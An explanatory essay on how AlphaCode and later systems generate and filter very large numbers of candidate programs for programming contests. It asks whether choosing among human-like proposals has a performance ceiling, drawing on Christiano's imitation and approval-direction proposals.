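# Massive sampling and filtering in competitive programming: what it shows about the limits of selection

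## Programming contests and the question of a selection ceiling

In competitive programming, people have a limited time to solve set problems by writing short programs, which a server checks automatically. The contests began in the 1970s. Three of them appear often in research on artificial intelligence: the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) for secondary-school pupils, the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) for university teams, and the online rounds that the website Codeforces holds about once a week.

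In *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) presented a DeepMind system that wrote up to a million programs for a single contest problem, discarded nearly all of them and submitted at most ten. It placed slightly below the middle of the field. AlphaCode 2 used the same method in 2023, with an added scoring model to help choose the ten. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) reported that their system outscored the best human contestant in an unofficial run on that year's IOI problems.

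In between, either the systems became much better at choosing among candidate programs, or the candidates themselves became much better. If better choosing explains the improvement, then a system that only picks from proposals resembling those people write can become very capable. If better candidates explain it, such a system may have a low limit. This limit, called the selection ceiling, is the best result anyone can get by choosing among a fixed model's outputs.

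### From statement to verdict

A typical contest has five to ten problems and lasts about three hours. Li and colleagues illustrate the format with the Codeforces problem "Backspace", which is small enough to work through in full.

The program reads two strings of lowercase letters, s and t. Someone types s from left to right but may press Backspace in place of any letter. Backspace deletes the last letter of the text so far, or does nothing if the text is empty. The program must print YES if this process can produce exactly t, and NO otherwise. One input file may hold up to 100,000 such pairs, with at most 200,000 letters in total, and the program has two seconds and 256 megabytes of memory.

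The example tests appear below the statement. They are a few inputs with their correct outputs, which any contestant may use. "Backspace" has four pairs. The string "ababa" can become "ba" but not "bb", "aaa" cannot become "aaaa", and "aababa" can become "ababa", so the expected output is YES, NO, NO, YES.

The obvious program tries every pattern of typing and pressing. A string of n letters has 2^n patterns, which is 64 for the longest example and about a trillion for a string of 40 letters. The program solves the examples instantly but would not finish a string of 100,000 letters in the lifetime of the universe.

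A fast program compares the two strings from the end. If the last letters match, it moves one place left in each string. If they differ, the typist must have pressed Backspace instead of typing that letter of s, which also deletes the letter before it, so the program drops two letters from s. Once all of t is matched, the answer is YES, because the typist can press Backspace for every remaining letter of s. If s runs out first, the answer is NO. The running time grows in proportion to the length of the strings. AlphaCode produced a correct Python program of about 25 lines that uses this rule.

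A third program could print YES whenever s ends with t. It would be very short, run quickly and get all four examples right, but it would be wrong. Typing the first two letters of "abc" and pressing Backspace instead of the third gives "a", yet "abc" does not end with "a".

The hidden tests are meant to catch programs of this kind. When a contestant submits a program, the server runs it on a much larger set of inputs that contestants cannot see, including edge cases and inputs near the maximum size. The contestant learns whether the program passed them all, but not necessarily why it failed. Wrong submissions carry a penalty, so contestants usually test and debug a program many times on their own machines before submitting it.

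### What a wrong answer costs, and what a rank means

The penalty for a wrong submission depends on the contest. Ficek and colleagues describe the rules of the 2025 ICPC World Finals, where teams of three shared one computer and had five hours to work on 12 problems. A problem counted as solved only if a submission passed every hidden test. Teams were ranked by the number of problems they solved, and penalty time broke ties. Each solved problem added the minutes elapsed before acceptance, plus 20 minutes for each earlier wrong submission. A team that solved a problem at minute 90 on its third attempt therefore took a penalty of 130 minutes. The top four teams received gold medals.

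A penalty like this restrains people well enough but would do little to restrain a system holding thousands of programs. Because the penalty affects only ties, the system could gain by submitting programs one after another until one passed. Any fair comparison therefore needs a hard cap on submissions. Li and colleagues allowed ten per problem, to stand in for the penalty and to stop the system from using the hidden tests as a search tool.

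The IOI also limits submissions, to 50 per problem in 2025. Contestants work alone, over two days, on six problems worth up to 100 points each. Each problem is divided into subtasks, which are versions of the problem with different limits on the input, and a submission earns the points of every subtask whose tests it passes. A slow but correct program, such as the one that tries every pattern in "Backspace", would earn points on a subtask with short strings, whereas it would earn nothing at the ICPC. Roughly the top twelfth of contestants receive gold, the next sixth silver and the next quarter bronze. Partial credit also matters for machines, because different submissions can earn points on different subtasks, and the subtask scores returned after each attempt can guide the next one.

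Codeforces ranks people across contests with its own version of Elo, the chess rating system, extended to contests with thousands of entrants. In Elo, the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win, and a player who does better than predicted gains points. *An Elo-like System for Massive Multiplayer Competitions* (2021) describes ad hoc heuristics in the Codeforces version meant to separate the top players and curb rating inflation, so the ratings are useful but are not clean statistical estimates.

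Problems receive ratings on the same scale. According to *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025), a benchmark of contest problems for language models, a problem has difficulty d if a contestant rated d has a 50% chance of solving it during the contest. "Backspace" has difficulty 1500. On the usual Elo curve the chance that a contestant rated r solves a problem of difficulty d is

1 / (1 + 10^((d − r)/400)),

which gives a contestant rated 1100 about one chance in eleven at "Backspace" and a contestant rated 1900 about ten in eleven.

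Li and colleagues call a rating of 1500 medium difficulty. That is fair for problems, which are rated from about 800 to 3500, but 1500 is a high rating for a person. *CodeElo* (2025), another benchmark, tabulated the ratings of Codeforces users in November 2024, and 1500 fell at about the 86th percentile. Codeforces gives the title of expert from 1600, master from 2100 and grandmaster from 2400. It also sorts its rounds into divisions by rating. Division 1 takes users rated 1900 and above, Division 2 those below 2100, and Divisions 3 and 4 those below 1600 and 1400. Finishing in the top half of a Division 2 round is therefore much easier than doing so in Division 1.

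A rating's percentile also depends on which users it is compared with. Li and colleagues estimated AlphaCode's rating at 1238, higher than those of 72% of users who had competed in the previous six months. In the *CodeElo* table, which uses a different date and a different set of users, the same rating is at the 61st percentile. A claim that a system "beats 85% of programmers" means little unless we know which programmers, and Codeforces users are self-selected in any case.

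### Samples, selectors and two ways to fail

A language model writes a program one token (a word fragment or symbol) at a time. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random using those probabilities, so two runs on the same problem will usually give different programs. A model used this way is a generator, each program it writes is a sample, and all the samples for one problem form the candidate pool. The selector is the method for choosing which samples to submit. It can involve running them on the example tests, grouping them by behaviour, scoring them with a second model, or a combination of these.

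Two measures separate the generator's performance from the selector's. The first, pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of k samples is correct. A perfect selector, which always finds a correct program if the pool contains one, would achieve this score. The second, 10@k, is the share of problems solved when the system draws k samples and may submit only ten. Li and colleagues also restrict the selector to information a human contestant could see, which includes the example tests but not the hidden tests. The difference between pass@k and 10@k is the selection gap.

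Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system attempts 100 problems. Its pool contains a correct program for 60 of them, and the selector submits one for 35. Then pass@k is 60%, 10@k is 35% and the selection gap is 25 points. One can write the result as a product,

10@k = pass@k × h,

where h is the selector's hit rate on problems it could have solved, in this case 35/60 or about 58%. The system failed on 65 problems. On 40 of those the pool held no correct program, and no selector of any quality would have helped. On the remaining 25 the right program was there and the selector passed it over.

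"Backspace" can produce either failure. If the pool contains only programs that try every pattern and programs that check whether s ends with t, no submission will succeed. But suppose 1,000 programs in the pool pass the example tests, and only one of them, which matches backwards from the end, is correct. The example tests cannot distinguish it from the others, and ten random picks would include it only 1% of the time. More submissions or a better selector would fix this second failure, but the first requires more samples or a better generator.

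A selection ceiling depends on the particular generator and on how many samples it can feasibly draw. AlphaCode's vocabulary had 8,000 tokens, so there are 8,000^200, or about 10^780, possible strings of 200 tokens. With unlimited samples, a generator that drew these strings uniformly would produce every correct 200-token program, and its selection ceiling would be perfect. But it would almost certainly not produce a working program in any feasible number of samples. A million samples are of some use only because training has concentrated the generator on text that looks like human code. The rate at which pass@k grows with k determines how much a larger pool would raise the ceiling.

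Reinforcement learning (RL) changes the generator itself. The trainer draws samples, rewards those that do well, and adjusts the model to make similar outputs more likely. In Ficek and colleagues' RL stage, the generator wrote 16 solutions to each training problem in a batch. The trainers compiled and ran them, giving a reward of 1 for full credit and 0 for anything less. This is also selection, in a sense, since running the tests identifies the good programs. But RL then updates the model, so the next samples come from a different generator with its own ceiling. Gains from RL are therefore not evidence of what selecting from a fixed generator's samples can achieve.

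### Imitation, approval and the worry about ability

The question has an older form in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. In *Against mimicry*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano considered a "copycat" agent, which predicts what its user would do and does that. Such an agent is attractive for safety because it should never do anything its user would not do, which would rule out most catastrophes. One obvious objection is that the user may not be much good at the task. Christiano's answer was that the machine could imitate a person who already has help from other AI systems. He worried more that machines cannot copy people exactly. In his example, a person stacks some blocks in three seconds and succeeds 95% of the time, while a robot needs ten seconds to stack them but can fail just as a person fails. By many natural measures of likeness, the robot's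 best imitation is to fail every time. Christiano's fallback is to let the system maximize something, for instance a rater's score for how well each action reproduces the intended behaviour.

That moves the design towards what he calls approval-direction, in which the system takes whichever action it expects a human overseer to rate highest. The machine must be able to come up with the action, and the overseer must be able to see that it is good. A related post, *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, works out a hybrid in which the machine tries to pass for the human, the human does the task in as machine-like a way as possible, and an evaluator tries to tell them apart. The hybrid reaches only the "intersection" of the two sets of abilities, which may be weaker than either. If the human can only walk and the machine can only crawl, the hybrid cannot move at all. Going further requires bootstrapping,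 which scales the system up in stages from that modest start. A machine that offers human-like actions for an overseer to choose from may therefore be unable to go far beyond people. How severe this limit is depends on facts about generators and selectors that we can't learn from the argument alone.

### Why contests are a favourable case

AlphaCode is built roughly like these proposals, with a generator trained on human programs and a selector that picks from its output. It wasn't designed for safety, and no person approves its choices, so contest results are evidence about the worry over ability but not about the hoped-for safety. It would be hard to find a more favorable test of ability, because a contest program can be judged within seconds at almost no cost, unlike a research plan or a legal brief. Once an experiment is over, researchers can also run the entire pool against the hidden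 tests to learn whether a failure came from the pool or from the selector, which they couldn't do in most other fields.

Setters also write new problems for each contest. To guard against leaks, Li and colleagues trained AlphaCode only on data that was public by 14 July 2021 and tested it on problems that appeared after 21 September 2021. Thousands of people attempt the same problems, which provides a human comparison. If choosing among human-like proposals reaches a limit even under these conditions, we should not expect it to do better where checking is slow or subjective. Success in contests would carry over less easily to those settings, because it might depend on the contest judge.

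The judge is nearly but not fully reliable, and with a million samples, some wrong program is likely to get through any gap in its tests. Li and colleagues ran into this when they built a dataset from Codeforces, because the site cuts off the display of tests longer than about 400 characters. They took 50 problems that one of their smaller models had apparently solved, given a million samples per problem. For each problem, they checked by hand one program that had passed the tests as collected, and 62% of these programs were wrong.

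They then made new tests by altering existing inputs, for example by changing an integer slightly or swapping characters, and kept an altered input only if 30 known correct programs all gave the same output on it. They also dropped problems whose tests were still inadequate. Among programs that passed the tests, the share that were wrong fell to 4%, or two in a sample of 50. Slow programs were harder to catch, and 46% of the passing programs were still either wrong or too slow for the real limits. Scores on the dataset are therefore somewhat inflated. AlphaCode's results on Codeforces itself do not include these false positives, because the site's own judge ran the full hidden tests.

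## What the generator proposes and how human-like it is

AlphaCode's generator learned to program from code that people had published, but its developers changed its training and sampling in ways that made it less of a straightforward imitator. Those changes affect what we can learn from its contest results about choosing among human-like proposals.

### Training on human code

Li and colleagues first trained their models on a snapshot of public GitHub repositories, a stage called pre-training. After they removed duplicates and files that looked machine-generated, 86 million files in twelve languages remained. These totaled 715 GB, about two fifths of it C++. They cut each file at a random point and trained the model to predict the second part from the first. They built models of five sizes, the largest with 41 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Many of their experiments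 used a smaller one with about a billion parameters, called the 1B model.

Pre-training teaches a model to write fluent code, but that isn't enough for contests. Li and colleagues used 117 recent problems as a validation set while developing the system. The pre-trained 1B model solved none of them with 13,000 samples per problem.

The second stage, fine-tuning, used 13,328 older contest problems with an average of about 920 human submissions each, or roughly 12 million in all, written in C++, Python or Java. The model learned to predict each submission token by token from the problem statement. Only 27% of the C++ submissions were correct, and just under half of the Python and Java submissions. A 1B model fine-tuned on this data without pre-training scored 10.5% on 10@100k, compared with 21.5% for one that went through both stages.

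Li and colleagues redesigned the network for speed because they planned to draw so many samples. The 1B model produced 4.7 samples per second on one chip. A version with standard attention (the mechanism that relates tokens to one another) solved about as many problems but produced only 0.4 samples per second.

### Moving away from plain imitation

Standard training raises the probability that the model gives to each token a person wrote. A model that learned this perfectly would write each kind of program as often as people submit it, mistakes included. To avoid reproducing the mistakes, Li and colleagues added a line to each training prompt that marked the submission as correct or incorrect. When they sampled from the model on a new problem, they always marked the solution as correct. This technique, called value conditioning, lets the model learn from wrong programs without being prompted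 to write them.

Li and colleagues also tried sampling with the "incorrect" label. This lowered 10@k but left pass@k about the same, so the pool contained a correct program about as often as before. They suggest that the pool held more programs that pass the example tests but fail the hidden ones, which would make correct programs harder to select.

A second change altered the training objective itself. The training data hold many different correct programs for each problem, and standard training penalises the model for giving a low probability to any of them. A contestant needs only one that works. AlphaCode therefore used a version of GOLD (generation by off-policy learning from demonstrations), which gives more weight to tokens the model already finds likely. In standard training, each token s in a human program pushes the model's parameters in the direction

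∇ log P(s),

which makes s more likely. GOLD multiplies this by the token's current probability, giving

P(s) ∇ log P(s).

AlphaCode used a gentler weight, max(√P(s), 0.05), where P(s) is the probability the model gives a token. A token with probability 0.81 has a weight of 0.9, one with probability 0.01 has a weight of 0.1, and any token below 0.0025 has the minimum weight of 0.05. The model therefore learns mostly from human code that is close to what it would already write.

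GOLD is classed as offline RL, in which the model learns from a fixed set of examples. It has little in common with Ficek and colleagues' RL, because AlphaCode's training never rewarded the generator for how its own programs ran.

The remaining change, tempering, concerns how strongly the model commits to one token over another. A model computes a score z for each possible next token and converts the scores to probabilities by

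P(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T),

where T is the temperature. Lowering T exaggerates the differences between scores and raising it flattens them. Tempering means setting T to something other than 1 during training. Dabre and Fujita (2020), in *Softmax Tempering for Training Neural Machine Translation Models*, had used values above 1 to prevent overfitting when translating between languages with little training text. That leaves the finished model with sharper preferences, which suits a translator that needs one good output. Li and colleagues went the other way and trained at T = 0.2.

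Suppose that 90% of human programs continue with token A and 10% with token B, and ignore GOLD. In training at T = 1, the model matches these shares when A's score is 2.2 higher than B's. At T = 0.2, a difference of 0.44 is enough. If we then sample at T = 1 from the model trained at T = 0.2, A's probability is only 61%. Training at a low temperature thus makes the distribution we sample from flatter, and Li and colleagues found that it reduced overfitting to the contest data.

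The best sampling temperature for models with tempering but no GOLD was 0.12, which in this example would give A about 97%, more than its share among people. Models with GOLD used a higher temperature, 0.25, presumably because GOLD had already done some of the sharpening during training. In this example, a temperature of 0.25 would give A 85%.

In an early training run, the 1B model began to get worse at predicting human solutions to validation problems after about 50,000 steps of fine-tuning, but its solve rate kept improving well beyond that point. Li and colleagues hypothesize that the model was moving probability from unusual solutions to typical ones, which hurts prediction overall but makes the model more likely to write a typical, working program.

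### Making the candidate pool varied

A million programs based on the same wrong idea are no more useful than one, so Li and colleagues varied the samples. They generated half in Python and half in C++. They also varied the problem labels in the prompt. After a contest, Codeforces labels each problem with a difficulty rating and tags such as "greedy" or "number theory", which name the kind of algorithm likely to help. The training prompts contained these real labels. New problems have none, so for each sample AlphaCode's prompt included a random rating between 800 and 3500 and a random choice from the 50 most popular tag combinations.

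The tags change what the generator writes. In the problem "Gregor and Cryptography", the input is a prime number P of at least 5, and the program must find two different numbers between 2 and P that leave the same remainder when P is divided by each. One can search for such a pair, or notice that 2 and P − 1 always leave remainder 1. Li and colleagues drew 2,048 samples with each of two tags. The model solved the problem 9 times with the tag "brute force" and 29 times with "number theory".

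The true tags, which are not normally available, worked no better than random tags drawn afresh for each sample, even though most of the random tags were wrong. With 1,024 samples per problem and ten submissions, the 1B model solved 13.5% of the validation problems with fresh random tags, 13.3% with the true tags, and 11.9% with one random set reused for all of a problem's samples. The sampling temperature mattered less, and a wide range of values gave similar results.

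### What the changes to training were worth

Li and colleagues added the changes one at a time to a plain 1B model and measured 10@k on the validation set after each. The selector always discarded samples that failed the example tests and picked at random from the rest, so differences between the rows come from the generator. They added clustering, which changes the selector, afterwards. Masked-word prediction is a side task in which the part of the network that reads the problem statement fills in hidden words.

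| Generator (each row adds to the one above) | 10@1k | 10@100k | 10@1M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 6.7% | 15.2% | 19.6% |
| + masked-word prediction | 6.6% | 17.0% | 20.7% |
| + tempering | 7.7% | 18.7% | 21.9% |
| + random tags and ratings | 6.8% | 19.3% | 22.4% |
| + correct/incorrect label and prediction | 10.6% | 20.2% | 23.2% |
| + GOLD | 12.4% | 21.5% | 24.2% |

The changes to training raised the solve rate at 100,000 samples from 15.2% to 21.5%, which is higher than the plain model reached with ten times as many samples. They helped most when there were few samples, nearly doubling the solve rate at 1,000 but raising it by less than a quarter at a million. Random tags and ratings lowered the solve rate at 1,000 samples, where there is little room to explore, and seem to have helped slightly with more samples. I would not read much into the effect of any single change,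 because it depends on the order in which the changes were added and several of the confidence intervals overlap.

### AlphaCode 2's generators

AlphaCode 2 kept most of this recipe but replaced the model with Gemini Pro, a general-purpose language model, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaCode 2 Technical Report* (2023). The team fine-tuned it with GOLD on about 15,000 problems and 30 million human programs, and then briefly on a second, higher-quality dataset that they did not describe. They varied the training settings to produce a family of models and divided the samples evenly among them. Each sample had its own random temperature, tags and rating.

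For AlphaCode 2, Google DeepMind dropped Python and sampled only in C++ because it found the C++ programs to be of higher quality. Fewer than 5% of the samples failed to compile, and about 5% passed the example tests, compared with under 1% for AlphaCode. The comparison is rough because the two systems faced different problems, but the samples had clearly improved before any selection. Google DeepMind published no ablation, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from Gemini Pro and how much from the extra data or the family of models.

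### Copying from people and resembling them

If AlphaCode solved new problems by retrieving old solutions, its results would be evidence about the training data and very little about selection. Li and colleagues checked this by running one solution from each training problem on the 117 validation problems, and solved none of them. When they split the problems at random instead of by date, the same method solved 4.1%, so copying can work if old and new problems are mixed.

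A check for whole-program copies would miss a system that lifted the important part of an old solution and rewrote the rest. Li and colleagues therefore took 50 C++ and 50 Python programs with which AlphaCode had solved validation problems, and found the longest stretch of characters that each shared with the training data. They did the same for human solutions, and the two distributions were similar. AlphaCode's average was slightly higher, but about 3% of human programs shared a stretch of more than 600 characters with a program in the contest data, compared with under 1% of AlphaCode's. Most of the text AlphaCode shared was routine code for reading input. The researchers also broke 50 of AlphaCode's solutions into fragments that appeared in the fine-tuning data, and found no case where it had copied the central idea.

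Resemblance is a separate matter from copying, since two people who have never seen each other's work may write nearly the same program. Lertbanjongngam, Chinthanet and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Competitive Programming AI*, compared 44 AlphaCode programs, which solved 22 Codeforces problems, with 31,736 human submissions to the same problems. They split each program into overlapping runs of three tokens and computed

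similarity = runs in both programs / runs in either program.

A score of 1 means the two programs have the same runs of tokens. AlphaCode's programs scored an average of 0.56 in C++ and 0.50 in Python against their closest human matches. Four were exact matches, all on problems rated 800, the easiest rating, where there may be few sensible ways to write the answer. Only 3.3% of the three-token runs in AlphaCode's C++ programs, and 8.9% in its Python programs, appeared in none of the human submissions.

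Lertbanjongngam and colleagues conclude that AlphaCode's code is a mixture of many people's code, but the evidence does not support a claim that strong. Three tokens is a very short run, and with up to a thousand human programs per problem in each language, most of the runs in almost any ordinary code would appear somewhere among them. The 0.56 figure is also hard to interpret without the same figure for pairs of human programs. The results support the weaker claim that AlphaCode's successful programs look like normal contest code.

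AlphaCode's programs can be much slower than the human programs they resemble. The same researchers generated inputs of the maximum size and timed each AlphaCode program against the human program most similar to it. Eight of AlphaCode's 22 C++ programs exceeded a five-second limit. The human counterparts of these eight all finished within 1.5 seconds, and seven of them within a tenth of a second. On the harder problems, the researchers often found needless nested loops in AlphaCode's code, so it could look human while using a worse algorithm.

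### The quality of a typical sample

All these comparisons used programs that had solved their problems, and such programs are a tiny part of the pool. When Li and colleagues drew a million samples per problem from the 41-billion-parameter model, an average of only 0.73% passed the example tests, rising to 1.47% on the problems the model solved. Among the human submissions in the validation set and a later test set, between 45% and 55% were correct, depending on the language. Those submissions had to pass the full set of tests, which is a harder standard than passing the examples.

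This comparison is biased against AlphaCode in some respects. People usually debug a program before submitting it, and those who have no idea how to solve a problem submit nothing. Li and colleagues also removed human programs that failed nearly every test when they built the dataset. AlphaCode's samples are unedited first drafts, many of them generated with a deliberately misleading tag. A fair comparison would use people's first drafts, which would shrink the gap. But the gap is more than sixtyfold, and I doubt that correcting for these differences would close it.

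Part of the model's weakness was in working out what to write. The problem "Mocha and Math" describes a series of operations on a list of numbers, and the solver has to realise that the answer is the bitwise AND of the whole list (a number that keeps only the binary digits set to 1 in every entry). The 1B model got 12% of samples right with the original statement and 56% when Li and colleagues rewrote it to ask for the AND directly. The share rose on all five problems they simplified, in one case from 1% to 85%. In another experiment, they swapped variable names at random until the statements no longer made sense, and the 1B model's solve rate only fell from 13.5% to 10.1%. It apparently relied on other cues, although larger models were more sensitive to the swaps.

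AlphaCode therefore tests selection with a generator far weaker than the people it learned from. Suppose we replaced its pool with human submissions, half of them correct on every problem. Ten random picks would all be wrong about once in a thousand problems, so clever selection would add almost nothing. Real problems vary too much to take that estimate literally, but AlphaCode's selector had a much harder task, because it had to find rare successes among hundreds of thousands of failures. Christiano's copycat agent, by contrast, would propose what a competent user might do. We can't tell from AlphaCode's results how far selection could go with a million proposals of that quality. It might go much further, or it might fail wherever competent people all miss the same idea.

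The results also don't isolate the effect of imitation plus selection, because the "correct" label and GOLD both pushed the generator towards programs more likely to work. At 100,000 samples, the full set of training changes accounted for more than six of the 1B model's 21.5 points. Some of the apparent success of selection therefore came from how Li and colleagues had trained the generator, which had already improved the pool of programs.

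## How the chance of a correct program grows with the number of samples

When correct programs are rare in a pool, the simplest remedy is to draw more samples. How much this helps depends on how rare the correct programs are, which varies enormously between problems.

### One problem

Suppose each sample for a certain problem has probability p of being correct, and the samples are independent. One sample fails with probability 1 − p, so all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one is correct is therefore

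pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

When each sample has a small probability p of being correct, drawing 1/p samples gives a 63% chance of getting at least one correct program, and drawing 3/p gives 95%. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) includes three short Python exercises on which the Codex model had success rates of 90%, 17% and 0.5%. Ten samples would give an 84% chance of solving the second exercise but only a 5% chance of solving the third. For the third, a hundred samples would raise the chance to 39%, and a thousand to 99%.

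The formula also covers AlphaCode's random tags, provided each sample gets its own, with p as the average success rate over the tags. Suppose one tag gives a 2% chance of a correct program, another gives none, and a coin toss decides between them. If we toss the coin for every sample, p is 1% and 100 samples succeed 63% of the time. If we toss it once and keep the tag for all 100, we succeed 87% of the time with the good tag and never with the bad one, or 43% overall. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that this kind of dependence between samples always lowers pass@k for a given average success rate. This dependence is a likely reason the 1B model did worse when Li and colleagues reused one set of random tags for a whole problem.

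### Estimating pass@k

In practice nobody knows p. One could draw k samples for each problem and check whether any is correct, but every problem would then score 0 or 1 and the result would be noisy. Chen and colleagues instead draw a larger number n, count the c correct samples and compute

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k samples that contain no correct program. With n = 10, c = 2 and k = 3, there are 120 ways to pick three samples, and 56 of them use only the eight wrong ones. The estimate is 1 − 56/120, or 0.533.

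Putting the observed success rate straight into the earlier formula underestimates pass@k on average. With a rate of 2/10, this shortcut gives 1 − 0.8³ = 0.488 for pass@3. To see the bias, consider a problem with p = 0.5, whose true pass@2 is 0.75. If we draw two samples, we get zero, one or two correct programs with probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The shortcut gives 0, 0.75 and 1 in these cases, which averages 0.625. Chen and colleagues' estimator gives 0, 1 and 1, which averages 0.75.

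The estimator works only up to k = n. Ten thousand samples per problem give no direct estimate of what a million would achieve.

### Why the average rises in a straight line

Codex solved 28.8% of a set of 164 exercises with one sample each, and 70.2% with a hundred. With a 28.8% success rate on every exercise, a hundred samples would have solved practically all of them. The share solved rose far more slowly because some exercises had success rates near 100% and others near zero.

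On any single problem, nearly all of the improvement comes as k rises from a tenth of 1/p to ten times 1/p. The chance of success is about 10% at the start of that range, 63% at 1/p, and over 99.9% at the end. In a hypothetical benchmark, 5% of the problems have a success rate p of 1 in 10, another 5% have 1 in 100, and so on down to 1 in 100 million. The other 60% are so hard that we can ignore them. The table shows the chance of solving a problem in each group.

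| Success rate per sample | 1,000 samples | 10,000 samples | 100,000 samples | 1,000,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 63% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 10% | 63% | 100% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
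| 1 in 100 million | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Average over the benchmark | 13.7% | 18.7% | 23.7% | 28.7% |

With ten times as many samples, each group of problems has the same chance of being solved that the next easier group had before. The average chance therefore rises by 5 percentage points with each tenfold increase, although no single problem improves at a steady rate. The average plotted against log k is a straight line, and its slope is the share of problems in each tenfold range of p.

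If we define a problem's difficulty as −log p, the curve of pass@k against log k is roughly the cumulative distribution of difficulty. *DecompRL* (2026) explains this in terms of information theory. A straight stretch means that problems are spread evenly over that range of difficulty, and a flattening curve means that few problems have success rates near 1/k. The spread need not be even, so a curve that is straight over three or four tenfold increases in k may not stay straight.

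Success rates also depend on the sampling temperature. For a Codex model with 679 million parameters, the best temperature was 0.2 for one sample and 0.8 for a hundred. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the greater diversity of samples at higher temperatures. With many samples, a lower success rate per sample on easy problems is acceptable if it gives some chance of solving the hard ones.

### AlphaCode's curves

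Li and colleagues found that AlphaCode's solve rate rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of k, the number of samples per problem. They measured 10@k, the share of problems solved with at most 10 submissions chosen from k samples, on the 117 validation problems for three sizes of model, all without clustering.

| Samples per problem | 1B model | 9B model | 41B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12.4% | 16.9% | 16.9% |
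| 10,000 | 17.3% | 22.6% | 23.9% |
| 100,000 | 21.5% | 27.1% | 28.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 24.2% | 30.1% | 31.8% |

For the 41B model, successive tenfold increases in the number of samples raised the solve rate by 7.0, 4.3 and 3.6 percentage points. Part of this slowdown comes from the limit of ten submissions, since Li and colleagues report that pass@k, which has no such limit, stays closer to a straight line on a log scale.

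With each tenfold increase in sampling, the number of extra samples grows much faster than the number of newly solved problems falls. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 samples per problem took about a million extra samples over the whole validation set and solved about eight more problems, or roughly 130,000 samples for each. Going from 100,000 to a million took 105 million extra samples and solved about four more, or 25 million for each, nearly 200 times as many.

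Larger models gain more from extra samples. Over the three tenfold increases, the solve rate rose by an average of 3.9 percentage points per step for the 1B model, 4.4 for the 9B model and 5.0 for the 41B model. The advantage of a larger model therefore grows with the target solve rate. The 1B model needed about ten times as many samples as the 41B model to solve 17% of the problems, but about a hundred times as many to solve 24%. A sample from the 41B model takes perhaps forty times as much computing, so the 1B model needs less computing to reach 17% but more to reach 24%. Li and colleagues likewise found that larger models overtook smaller ones when enough computing was available for sampling.

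A simple model of how programs go wrong would explain the steeper slope. *A short comment on AlphaCode* compares the system to well-trained monkeys typing *Hamlet*, and suggests that the number of samples required probably grows exponentially with the length of the program. Suppose that a correct program takes m good choices in a row, and that the generator makes each one with probability q. Then

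p = q^m.

If a generator makes each choice correctly with probability q = 0.9, a program of 50 choices is correct about once in 190 samples, and a program of 100 choices about once in 38,000. With a better generator, for which q = 0.95, these figures fall to about 13 and 170. The improvement makes a correct sample about 15 times as likely for the shorter program and more than 200 times as likely for the longer one.

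In this model, a better generator helps most on the hardest problems. It also brings the success rates closer together, so problems whose rates differed by a factor of ten now differ by a factor of about three. Each tenfold range of p now contains about twice as many problems, so the slope doubles. Real programs are less regular, because some choices are much harder than others and many different programs can be correct. *A short comment on AlphaCode* also cautions that only an experiment could confirm the exponential growth.

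### A hundred samples in place of a million

AlphaCode 2 provides the clearest evidence of how much a better generator helps. Google DeepMind tested it on 77 problems from 12 Codeforces contests. With a million samples per problem, it solved 43%, compared with 25% for the original AlphaCode. It needed only about 100 samples per problem to match the original's result with a million.

AlphaCode 2's solve rate rose from 25% to 43% over four tenfold increases in the number of samples, an average of 4.5 percentage points per increase. This was close to the average gain of the earlier 41B model, which was tested on a different set of problems, but AlphaCode 2 started from a much higher solve rate.

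At 100 samples, AlphaCode 2's improvement probably came almost entirely from the generator rather than from the new scoring model that helped choose its submissions. About 5% of its samples passed the example tests, which leaves an average of five candidates from a pool of 100, and the system could submit ten, so there was little to choose between. More samples would pass on easy problems, but most of those would probably be correct.

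The factor of 10,000 overstates how much likelier correct programs had become. AlphaCode's 25% counts only problems it solved with ten programs picked from a million, and for other problems its samples probably included correct programs that it didn't submit. Comparing pass@k for both systems would give a smaller factor. Google DeepMind did not publish that comparison, but even if the factor were a few hundred, most developers could not afford to make up the difference by sampling more.

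### Repeated sampling with general-purpose models

AlphaCode's generator had specialised training, so ordinary language models might not behave the same way. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Large Language Monkeys*, using open models that are now far behind the best. They drew up to 10,000 samples per problem on several benchmarks, including the test problems of CodeContests, the dataset Li and colleagues built for AlphaCode. They measured pass@k, which they call coverage, so their figures assume perfect selection.

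On CodeContests, Google's small Gemma-2B model solved 0.02% of problems with one sample and 7.1% with 10,000. The rate rose more than 300-fold, but by an average of less than 2 percentage points for each tenfold increase in samples. If each sample had had a 0.02% chance of solving any given problem, 10,000 samples would have solved 86% of the problems. The model's successes must therefore have been concentrated on a small number of problems.

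Eight Pythia models, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, solved no CodeContests problems with 10,000 samples per problem. Brown and colleagues suspect that the models were trained on too little code. Yet on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, a Pythia model with 160 million parameters solved 0.27% of problems with one sample and 57% with 10,000. Only the final answer counts on MATH, and it is often a short number that even a weak model may hit by luck. Such a model is much less likely to produce, by chance, a program that passes a full set of hidden tests.

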